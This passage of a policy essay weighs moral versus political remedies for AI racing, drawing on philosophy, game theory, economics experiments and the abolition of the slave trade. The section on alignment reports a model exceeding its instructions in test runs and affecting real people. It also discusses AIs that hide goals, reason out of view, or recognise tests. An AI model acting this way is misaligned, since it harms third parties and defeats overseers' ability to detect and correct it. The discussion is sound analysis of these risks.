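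Anthropic was ahead and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but does not want the industry to supervise itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was then talking about a potential market of $30 trillion, and that Amodei was very concerned about the risks but not enough to delay the share sale. Altman, by contrast, postponed OpenAI's sale, saying that the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

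Some of the evidence is hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from passing stricter ones, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from being sued. A company using regulation to protect itself would normally want both protections. Anthropic also met part of Sacks's challenge by delaying its training without waiting for a law. It announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading, too late to help sell them, although the company still gains from a higher share price.

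A rule can be good even if the company that asked for it profits from it. DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs, and the ban on them still protected the ozone layer. Accusations of regulatory capture are weak grounds for having no rules, but they are a good reason to let people outside the industry write the rules and to check whether smaller developers could comply.

### Whether leading by example speeds up the race

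Anthropic defends its place at the frontier with a strategy it calls the "race to the top", in which it tries to show that careful practices are possible so that market pressure will spread them. Amodei gives the example of recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Within days of Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, OpenAI made one too, which suggests that one company's example can influence another, at least for practices that require little sacrifice.

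Amodei admits that a leading company also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore pushes its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best safety practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the harm from the second race outweighs the benefit of the first. Several former allies in the AI safety community have broken with Anthropic for similar reasons. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement.

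Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gave a numerical argument against stopping alone. Suppose Anthropic thinks things have about an 80 per cent chance of going well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if a competitor does. Stopping alone would then make the outcome worse. But every company can reason the same way. If three companies each believe they are safer than the other two, at least two of them are wrong, yet all three keep going. The argument also gives none of them a reason to refuse a joint slowdown that would raise the chance of success to 90 per cent.

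Anthropic may be able to set an example without leading. Amodei grants that the strategy also works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. The case for staying in front therefore depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling to second place, and on whether that loss would do more harm than the extra speed does now.

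## Proposals to make people wiser or more moral

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei wrote about the power that AI would bring and called it unclear whether our "social, political, and technological systems possess the maturity to wield it". This was eight months before he proposed to pace the frontier. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, observes that the warning also suits Anthropic's marketing, since the company sells itself on safety. But the worry is much older than Anthropic, and people with no commercial interest in it have shared it.

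### Power that outgrows wisdom

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Einstein and nine other scientists warned in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. "We have to learn to think in a new way", they wrote. Much of their argument was about incentives. They expected any ban on hydrogen bombs to collapse once a war began, because a side that built the bombs would defeat a side that did not. States would therefore have to give up war itself and accept "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". The new thinking they wanted was largely a matter of imagination, since they believed people scarcely realised that they and their own children were in danger. Acting on that warning would require better foresight but no more altruism than before.

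The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas made a more distinctly moral argument in *Technology and Responsibility* (1973). He wrote that earlier ethics had dealt with neighbours and contemporaries. An honest person needed no science to know what was right, and nobody blamed him for what followed long afterwards. Modern technology, however, has effects that spread across the planet, accumulate and often cannot be undone. Jonas therefore proposed a new rule, that people's actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He argued that this rule does not follow from Immanuel Kant's test, whether one could will that everyone act the same way, because there is no logical contradiction in wanting a happy present even if it meant having no future.

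Jonas developed these ideas in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). Because people can do more than they can foresee, he treated ignorance as a reason for restraint. He recommended a "heuristics of fear", which gives bad forecasts more weight than good ones. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes his rule that nobody may ever gamble with humanity's existence. He addressed his argument to public policy and said that private conduct was too small in scale to matter. But elected governments answer to the living, and "the non-existent has no lobby". Jonas had no good answer to this problem. In the book, he considered whether an autocracy might impose sacrifices more easily than a democracy, and critics accused him of favouring ecological dictatorship.

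In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity's power has outgrown its wisdom since the first atomic bomb. He estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) within a century. He puts the risk at one in ten from AI that escapes human control and one in thirty from engineered pandemics, but only one in 10,000 from all natural causes combined. These are personal estimates, but human causes would still pose far more risk than natural ones even if the estimates contained large errors. Ord also argues that each country provides too little protection against extinction because such protection is a global public good and most of its beneficiaries are not yet born.

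In these works, "wisdom" covers foresight, concern for others and institutions that can act on both. The argument that people fall short morally is strongest when the victims live in the future, as with climate change.

### What counts as a moral solution

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished political from psychological solutions to a prisoner's dilemma. A political solution changes the players' situation, either by making the selfish choice impossible or by using rewards and penalties so that it no longer benefits them, while a psychological solution changes the players themselves. Parfit's moral solutions are psychological ones in which people cooperate for moral reasons. He described four: people might become trustworthy, reluctant to free ride, more altruistic, or unwilling to do what they could not rationally want everyone to do.

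Each proposal would have a different effect on the two developers, who earn 3 each if both are careful and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 1.

| Change in both developers | Effect on their choices | What each must still know |
|---|---|---|
| **They keep their promises** | Each can promise to be careful if the other does | That the other's promise is good |
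| **They dislike free riding** | Racing against a careful rival loses its appeal, which leaves an assurance problem | That the other will be careful |
| **They do only what they could want everyone to do** | Both are careful, since 3 is better than 2 | Nothing |
| **They care enough about each other's payoff** | Care is better whatever the other does | Nothing |

For the last row, suppose that each developer values the other's payoff at 60 per cent of its own. Against a careful rival, care is then worth 3 + 1.8 = 4.8 and racing 4 + 0.6 = 4.6. Against a racing rival, care is worth 3.4 and racing 3.2. Care is better in both cases, as it is for any weight above one half. Trustworthy or fair-minded developers would still need verification, but sufficiently altruistic ones would not, although a selfish rival could exploit them.

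Parfit thought moral solutions were often better than political ones, partly because nobody has to enforce them. He also pointed out that a political solution is itself a public good. Everyone benefits from a good law whether or not they worked to get it passed, so somebody has to be public-spirited enough to start. He thought this problem was worse where no government exists, as with the spread of nuclear weapons.

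### Persson and Savulescu's argument for moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu want to address collective-action failures by changing people's psychology through every available means, including drugs and genetic modification. They first made the case in 2008 and expanded it in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012).

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue from the premise that harming is easier than helping. They note that most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever get the chance to save as many. A life depends on countless conditions, so a killer need only remove one, while a rescuer who secures one must rely on luck for the others. At the extreme, a superpower could make worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever, but nobody could guarantee that such life will continue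 for ever.

The bioethicist John Harris rejects the premise that it is easier to harm people than to help them. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he cites a passenger who overpowered a bomber on a 2009 flight carrying 290 people, and he argues that permanently preventing a disease such as smallpox probably saves at least as many lives as the disease had taken. Persson and Savulescu answer that the passenger could save those lives only because somebody had threatened them. Eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign in every country, whereas an attacker who released a modified virus in the major airports might kill as many people much faster. Persson and Savulescu have the stronger argument. Missile defence is likewise harder than attack, because it must stop nearly every warhead.

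Persson and Savulescu's next premise, in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017), is that evolution gave people a narrow moral concern. For most of human history, people lived in small groups with simple tools and could affect only their surroundings and the near future. Persson and Savulescu say that people still care most about family and friends and are nearly indifferent to strangers. They add that people care more about one identifiable victim than about statistics, and more about next year than the next century.

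Persson and Savulescu argue that science is giving small groups, and eventually individuals, the means to kill millions. Even if hardly anyone wants to, a population of billions will contain some people who do. Moral education has improved people only a little since the time of Confucius, the Buddha and Socrates, so they conclude that researchers should look for biomedical ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

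In 2008 Persson and Savulescu wrote that a safe and effective treatment for moral enhancement should be compulsory, "like education or fluoride in the water", because those who most needed it would be least likely to take it. Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, reports that they have since moved away from this position. By 2017 they were describing biomedical treatment as one tool among several, and social measures as very important.

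No biomedical treatment exists that makes people more moral, and Persson and Savulescu concede that finding one may take too long. The best-known candidate was the hormone oxytocin, which seemed to make people more trusting in a 2005 experiment. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues later found that it made people favour their own group, the opposite of what Persson and Savulescu's argument requires, and in 2020 a much larger replication found no overall effect on trust. Some ethicists now discuss psychedelic drugs instead, and a review called *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* is planned. In *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, Kudlek (2022) found no consensus on any important aspect of the subject.

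The premises also describe two different moral failings. Indifference to distant strangers is nearly universal and helps explain weak climate policy, while the wish to kill millions is extremely rare. A drug that made ordinary people somewhat more generous might help with climate change, but it would do little to stop a terrorist from releasing a virus.

### Freedom, institutions and the dangerous few

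Harris objects that moral enhancement would take away the freedom to do wrong. He quotes God's line in *Paradise Lost* that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall", and argues that an act is not virtuous if the person could not have done otherwise. Persson and Savulescu reply that a good person already finds some acts unthinkable and is still free, and that an enhanced person would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today.

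This reply works less well for their thought experiment of a "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only the atrocious ones. *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016) defends the machine because it protects victims and leaves everyone else with extensive freedom. But as *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* notes, someone who cannot act on a bad motive still has the motive. The machine is therefore closer to perfect policing than to a way of making people more moral.

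Harris writes that freedom may be more precious than life, which is hard to accept when protecting a murderer's freedom means letting other people die. His objection is stronger against compulsory treatment, which would alter billions of people who were never going to kill anyone. Jonas agreed that technology had outrun ethics, but as early as 1973 he opposed controlling behaviour with drugs or electrodes. He thought it would turn "responsible subjects" into "programmed behavior systems", even if they consented.

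A different objection is that institutions shape morality more than biology does. Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan compare hostility to outsiders with the armour that some water fleas grow only if they detect a predator nearby. People who grow up safe, healthy and prosperous tend to extend their concern to other races, foreigners and even animals. If this is right, an arms race makes people less moral by making them feel threatened, and the threat may have to be reduced before people become more moral. Persson and Savulescu respond that parents in the safest countries still favour their own children, and that few rich countries meet the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. These facts show that concern remains uneven, but not that a drug would widen it more than security and schooling already have.

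People would also have to design and run any moral enhancement programme. *Moral enhancement won't work* (2014), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, points out that if people are as morally deficient as advocates of enhancement claim, they will design a deficient programme. Treating the designers first would not help, because untreated people would have to choose the treatment.

The hardest objection to answer is that making people less likely to cause a catastrophe may not be enough if more people gain the means to cause one. Suppose that 1,000 people can make a weapon capable of killing millions, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using it. The chance that at least one does so is 63 per cent. A treatment that halved each person's chance would reduce this to 39 per cent. But if the technology then spread to 10,000 people, the risk would rise to over 99 per cent, even with everyone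 treated. Harris makes the same point without numbers, and adds that moral enhancement would not prevent disasters caused by incompetence. It also would not remove the unilateralist's curse, which affects people who already mean well.

Gibson suggests that a voluntary programme might still work, by analogy with herd immunity. If each person who behaves badly leads two others to copy him, treating just over half the population would make bad behaviour die out, because each case would lead to fewer than one more. This is plausible for tax evasion or littering, which people do partly because others do, but much less so for a lone attacker who does not care what his neighbours think.

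### Policing and global governance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from the same arithmetic but looks elsewhere for a remedy. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, which stands for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion using some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. His hypothesis, which he does not claim is true, is that technology will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve its worst coordination problems, and people have a wide variety of motives.

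Moral enhancement would change people's motives. Bostrom suggests that if any individual could cause mass destruction, halving the number of people willing to do it might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. This is because the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to many thousands, and halving the number who are willing makes a difference only if the number needed falls between the old total and the new one. Better motives would also do little to prevent harmful activities from which billions of people each gain. If people resisted temptations worth up to 2 per cent of their income instead of 1 per cent, that would prevent only the disasters in which each person's gain lay between those two figures.

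Moral improvement is more promising when only a few states have the dangerous technology. Bostrom says a first-strike weapon would be much less alarming if the states that had it regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of a few governments is hard, but much easier than changing those of every potential terrorist. By this reasoning, moral improvement would have helped more with the nuclear arms race than it would with do-it-yourself biology. Persson and Savulescu placed the emphasis the other way around in 2008.

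Bostrom thinks general protection would require extremely effective policing within states and strong global governance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts officers, who can send a drone or the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person each year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

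A government with this power could stop an opposition party as easily as a terrorist. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in 2008 that totalitarian states have tended to weaken when leaders died or when citizens and officials could see freer countries doing better. Surveillance would help a regime survive a leader's death, and a world government would leave no freer countries for comparison. Ord counts a permanent global tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so the Panopticon might prevent one such catastrophe by causing another. It would also give a small group of operators power over everyone else, the kind of danger it was meant to remove.

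Bostrom says he leaves most of the drawbacks aside because people already know them. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* defends him, noting that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if an invention would let a single attacker kill on a vast scale. But Bostrom also writes that in some cases the surveillance system would have to exist before the invention. Governments would then have to build it without knowing whether they needed it. His narrower proposals carry less risk of tyranny. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so laboratories would not need their own machines, and employers could screen the staff of the most dangerous laboratories.

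Policing cannot restrain the states that carry it out, and Bostrom says little about how rival states would come to accept a stronger authority over them. The governments that rejected international control of atomic energy in 1946 would have had to solve that problem first.

### What students do in public goods games

Experiments give some idea of how moral people already are. In a common version of the public goods game, four players each receive 20 tokens. Each token a player contributes pays 0.4 tokens to every player, including the giver.

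Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr (2001) asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, though usually a little less than the others' average. About 30 per cent gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave. Another 14 per cent gave more as the others' average rose, but only up to a point, after which they gave less.

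This mixture is enough to make cooperation collapse. Suppose a group has one free rider and three conditional cooperators, who each start by giving 10 tokens. Each cooperator sees the other three players give an average of 6.7 tokens and gives that much in the next round. The average then falls to 4.4, and by the fifth round each cooperator gives only 2. Without the free rider, the three cooperators would have kept giving 10 tokens each.

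Fehr and Gächter (2000) tested a remedy by letting players, in some rounds, see what each of the others had contributed and pay to reduce one another's earnings. Without punishment, contributions decayed towards zero. When the groups changed every round, punishment raised average contributions from about 19 to 58 per cent of the tokens. When the same four players stayed together, it raised the average from about 38 to 85 per cent, and contributions rose as soon as punishment became available.

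Punishment is a political solution in Parfit's sense, but it worked here because of the players' morals. In a changing group, a player who paid to punish a free rider would probably never meet that person again, so others got the benefit. Selfish players would have left the punishing to somebody else. But enough students were angry at free riders to pay for it themselves, and the threat of punishment made even the selfish ones contribute.

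### From students to states and firms

The pattern holds outside the laboratory, at least in small communities. Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) ran a similar game with members of 49 groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, partly because their members spent more time on patrol. Character and monitoring worked together, as in Ostrom's villages.

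States and firms differ from these players in several ways. Psychologists have repeatedly found that groups playing a prisoner's dilemma against other groups cooperate less than individuals do, according to a 2003 review by Tim Wildschut and colleagues. A country of conditional cooperators may therefore behave worse than its citizens would. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* sound like conditional cooperators, but few of them decide how fast their companies go. The executives who do must answer to investors, and if a company loses its lead by slowing down, a less scrupulous firm may take its place. Hardin thought conscience eliminates itself in this way.

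Punishment is also much easier in the laboratory than between governments. Fehr and Gächter's players saw exactly what everyone had contributed, and those who were punished could not retaliate. Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) let players retaliate and found that they punished free riders less and cooperation broke down. In some of the 16 cities where Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game, players also punished those who had contributed generously, and punishment did little to raise contributions. A government punishing a nuclear-armed rival for breaking a treaty often has to rely on disputed intelligence, and it must expect the rival to retaliate.

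## Objections to treating the problem as a moral one

Making citizens kinder, through schooling or the drugs Persson and Savulescu hope for, might not make their governments kinder. The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr gave the classic argument for this in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932). He was answering clergymen and educators who expected goodwill and reason to spread from people to nations. He accepted that individuals can put others' interests before their own, but thought groups find this much harder because they have less sympathy for outsiders and less capacity for self-criticism.

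### Whether states can act on their citizens' morals

Niebuhr thought even citizens' virtues could make a nation more selfish. PEN America's *The Self-Deceptions of Empire* quotes his line that patriotism "transmutes individual unselfishness into national egoism". A soldier's readiness to die for his country is unselfish, but it makes the country more dangerous to its neighbours.

Conscientious leaders have a similar difficulty. Two developers who each value the other's payoff at 60 per cent of their own will both be careful. A president who cares as much about her counterpart's payoff may think she has no right to act on that concern, because she would be risking her citizens' lives and money. She then makes the same choice as a selfish player would, but out of duty.

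Realists in international relations put more weight on competition. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that no higher authority protects states, so a state that neglects its own power loses ground to others, whatever its leaders' character. Companies face similar pressure. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and in November ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that his company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

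The best evidence against the realists is Britain's campaign to end the Atlantic slave trade. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) calls it the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew more than half the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and Britain then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trading. The paper estimates that this cost an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year, including ships, lost trade and higher sugar prices. About 5,000 Britons died, many from disease. Rich countries' aid without commercial conditions, by comparison, averaged 0.23 per cent of national income between 1975 and 1996.

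Britain's rivals defected, as a realist would expect. Slave traders changed flags to avoid British patrols, and the trade still carried an average of 525,000 people per decade between 1811 and 1850. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55 to 15 per cent. The patrols also caused a war scare with the United States and damaged relations with France. Yet Britain persisted until Brazil and Cuba, the last large importers, enforced their own bans under British pressure.

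Sceptics have looked for a selfish motive, and Kaufmann and Pape answer four such explanations.

| Self-interested explanation | Kaufmann and Pape's answer |
|---|---|
| Slavery in the sugar islands was already declining, so Britain gave up little | Sugar production reached a record in 1805 |
| Britain wanted control of the seas and of African trade | Its West African bases were far from the valuable sea routes, and the promised trade did not appear |
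| Britain wanted to deny slaves to competing sugar growers | By the late 1830s this mainly helped British planters, who had lost their influence, while most Britons faced higher prices |
| Britain did not realise what the campaign would cost | Opponents publicised the costs, and in 1833 Parliament voted £20 million to compensate slave owners, a sum that shocked people at the time |

The historian Eric Williams made the first of these arguments in 1944. Kaufmann and Pape call it discredited, but some historians still defend parts of it. David Ryden argued in 2009 that a glut of sugar made Parliament more willing to act in 1807. That could help explain the date of the ban, but not Britain's actions over the next sixty years. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), Gwee and Tan studied parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that principle explained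 support for the patrols better than interest did.

The campaign offers less support for the hope of universal benevolence. Its core supporters were Protestants outside the established Church, who believed that God would punish England for slavery and wanted to reform all of English society. They were never a majority, but at several points they held the balance of power between the two main parties and could demand action in return for support. When other countries refused to help, the campaign became a matter of national pride, and patriotism, which Niebuhr blamed for national selfishness, helped sustain an unselfish policy.

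Kaufmann and Pape know of only one clear case of such costly moral action by a state, Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Britain also had the world's strongest navy and could lose a large trade without risking its independence, whereas a government that fears a rival's decisive weapon can sacrifice much less. The case therefore shows that states can act on their citizens' morals, but it does not refute the claim that they rarely do so at great cost.

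Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) offers a second reply to the realists. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even against opponents that had none, such as North Vietnam. Tannenwald argues that American leaders came to see such use as illegitimate as well as unwise. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they needed to destroy the taboo, which suggests that they already felt constrained by it.

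Self-interest could also explain much of this restraint. Scientists advising the Pentagon concluded in 1967 that nuclear weapons would be of little use in the Vietnamese jungle and might provoke nuclear attacks on crowded American bases. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), stresses leaders' fear of setting a precedent and damaging their country's reputation. The taboo also looks weak among the public. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) asked Americans how they would destroy a terrorist laboratory. About a fifth preferred a nuclear strike when it was as likely to work as a conventional one, and about half did when it was twice as likely to work. Officials may feel the taboo more strongly than voters, but the slave-trade campaign is better evidence of moral restraint because Britain paid so heavily for it.

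### Goodwill does not align an AI

An AI developer could have excellent motives and no rivals and still build something it cannot control, because the AI might have aims of its own. Physicists in 1946 did not have this worry about the atomic bomb. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that anyone who built a superhuman AI with current methods would cause human extinction.

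The argument starts with how companies make AI. Engineers adjust billions of numbers until a model behaves well in training, rather than writing its goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour there. Evolution, for example, favoured ancestors who had many children, yet their descendants use contraception and enjoy sweeteners with no calories. An AI might likewise acquire goals that match its makers' wishes in training but depart from them once it has more power. Researchers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to take over, and must then rely on them with one that is strong enough, when they could not try again if the methods failed.

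Developers would not face a prisoner's dilemma if they all believed that anyone who raced ahead alone would die along with everyone else. But they disagree about the danger, so the unilateralist's curse still applies.

The conclusion is far from proven, and the evidence on current models is mixed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, originally written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judged most language models fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones. Since then, models have misbehaved outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a government test in which Claude Mythos 5 exceeded its instructions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The testers had given the model internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off.

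In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards worked. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

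Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape a model's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) also warns that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read their written reasoning may miss problems. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related weakness, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

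In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that would reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods significantly reduced all ten and worked on larger models. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, researchers could already measure these faults with public tests, and nobody has a comparable test for goals that a model hides.

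Advocates of coordination reply that it can give researchers time to solve the technical problem. Suppose researchers have a 10 per cent chance each year of finding a reliable way to align powerful AI. If a race ends in two years, they have a 19 per cent chance of finding it in time, while a ten-year halt would give them a 65 per cent chance. A halt might deprive them of the stronger models they need to study, but even if that cut their yearly chance to 5 per cent, they would have a 40 per cent chance over the ten years.

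This reply works unless the yearly chance is close to zero, in which case a halt would have to last indefinitely. The two kinds of work also compete for money and people. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated the choice in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, and their positions converged considerably as they revised their arguments. For Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the crux is what safety requires. If it mainly takes operational excellence and people who care, Anthropic could probably achieve it, but if the problems go well beyond that, the outlook is grim for everyone.

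### Changing the device instead of the people

The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, thought that engineers could often solve social problems without reforming people. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he argued that a social remedy requires many people to change their behaviour, often every day, whereas a few people can design a new device. An intrauterine contraceptive, for instance, requires one decision instead of many, and a safer car protects even bad drivers. Weinberg thought the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing to a technological fix for war, because it made attack too dangerous even for leaders who did not value peace.

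Two years later, Hardin denied that population growth or the arms race had a technical solution. Weinberg's claim was more modest than his examples suggest. He conceded that technological fixes could leave the underlying problem in place and create new ones, and he valued them partly because they gave society time to change. Supporters of an AI pause argue the reverse, that a social agreement would give engineers time.

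*Three Rules for Technological Fixes* (Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson, 2008) proposes rules for telling when a technological fix will work. It compares vaccines, which have been a great success, with efforts to teach children to read, where decades of research have brought much less progress.

| Rule | Vaccines | Teaching children to read |
|---|---|---|
| The technology itself contains most of the link between cause and effect | A vaccine produces immunity in very different clinics and countries | Results depend on the teacher, the child, the school and the home |
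| People can judge the effects by fairly uncontroversial measures | Fewer people catch the disease | People dispute what to measure and what caused any improvement |
| Research improves a standard technique that already works | Researchers build on earlier vaccines | No single method works reliably enough to build on |

Substitutes for CFCs pass all three tests. A new refrigerant works the same way in any suitable refrigerator, and scientists can measure the CFCs left in the air. Missile defence fails the first test because an enemy responds with decoys. Alignment training does not yet pass the first test either, if what works in one setting fails in another. The training passes the second only for faults researchers can measure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accepts that nobody can claim progress in alignment without measuring it.

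Even a fix that passes the tests may leave a collective-action problem over who pays for it or uses it. A vaccine protects the person who takes it, which makes it easier to sell than a filter that mostly protects the buyer's neighbours. DuPont had little reason to develop CFC substitutes until it expected regulation. If a reliable way to align AI delayed a company by three months, the company might skip it to stay ahead, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where taking precautions puts a team at a disadvantage in the race. Engineers could remove this temptation completely only by making the safe method as fast and cheap as the unsafe one.

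### Who "humanity" is

Moral appeals to humanity as a whole, such as Einstein's call for a new manner of thinking, do not specify who has to change first. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg object to this way of talking about humanity in *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014), an essay on climate change. They point out that a small group of British factory owners, not the human species, chose steam power. In the early twenty-first century, the richest 7 per cent of people produced about half of all carbon dioxide emissions, and the poorest 45 per cent produced 7 per cent. Asking everyone for restraint makes the same demand of both groups.

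The historian E. H. Carr had made a more general version of the charge in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), arguing that powerful groups tend to present their own interests as everyone's and that countries satisfied with the existing order naturally praise peace. Niebuhr had similar suspicions. The Carnegie Council, summarizing an essay on his work, explains that moral language without self-criticism distracts from the real motives of the statesmen who use it. *Myths and Lessons of Liberal Intervention* makes a similar complaint about the campaign against the slave trade, which it says people cite in support of interventionist or imperialist agendas while neglecting Brazil's part in ending its own trade.

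Averages can hide the same conflicts. Suppose a policy brings the world 100 units of benefit and 60 units of harm. Humanity gains 40, but a coal region that bears 30 units of the harm and receives 1 unit of the benefit loses 29, so it has good reason to fight the policy. Aklin and Mildenberger found this conflict at the centre of climate politics, and calling the region's voters unwise would not reduce their loss. With AI, investors would receive much of the profit from faster development, while people with no shares and no vote on the matter would bear much of the risk. Those who warn of the danger may also gain from the rules they propose, which is why they are accused of regulatory capture.

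But complaints about who gains and who pays are moral complaints too. Someone who says rich polluters should bear the cost is appealing to fairness. The objection defeats vague appeals to "humanity", but someone making a moral argument can name the people responsible and say what they owe. Weak groups also use the language of common humanity against strong ones, as abolitionists did with their emblem of a kneeling slave who asks, "Am I not a man and a brother?" Niebuhr himself thought justice needed power behind it, and in 1932 he suggested that black Americans might win their rights through boycotts and other non-violent pressure. Some dangers do threaten everyone, though people may still disagree about who should pay to prevent them.

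### Moral conviction and compromise

Moral language can also make bargains harder to reach. Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Edward Sargis (2005) compared attitudes that people considered moral with attitudes they held just as strongly for other reasons. People with stronger moral convictions wanted more distance from those who disagreed with them, and in one experiment they sat further away. In groups whose members disagreed, those with stronger moral convictions showed less goodwill and had more trouble agreeing even on a procedure for settling the dispute. This matters for treaties because rivals who cannot agree on substance often begin with procedure.

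Timothy Ryan (2017) found in surveys that people who saw a political issue in moral terms were more likely to oppose compromises, punish politicians who made them and give up material gains. But these people may have been stubborn for reasons the surveys did not measure. Rabia Kodapanakkal and colleagues (2022) therefore ran experiments in which they assigned Americans moral or non-moral arguments against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Both kinds of argument persuaded people. The moral arguments also made people see the issue as more moral and less open to compromise, whereas the non-moral ones, such as that the technology was expensive, made them see it as less moral.

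This is fairly direct evidence against using moral appeals where another argument would persuade people just as well. But it comes from individual Americans, who, unlike diplomats, don't have instructions, expertise and long practice in dealing with opponents. Nobody has shown that moral framing changes the outcome of an arms-control negotiation.

Moral conviction also motivates people in ways that a willingness to compromise cannot. Skitka and Bauman found in 2008 that people with stronger moral convictions about the candidates were more likely to vote, though one vote hardly ever changes a result. Advocates of moral framing can therefore argue that it helps overcome free riding, and that a movement willing to trade away anything is unlikely to sustain a costly policy for sixty years. People with strong convictions can still bargain. The 1833 law that freed slaves in Britain's colonies compensated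 the owners and gave the slaves nothing. Many abolitionists found these terms repugnant, but compensating the owners helped get the law through Parliament.

### How much risk is acceptable

Most decisions about dangerous technology involve both moral and technical problems, which all these arguments treat as separate. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how sure they need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should demand stronger evidence that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

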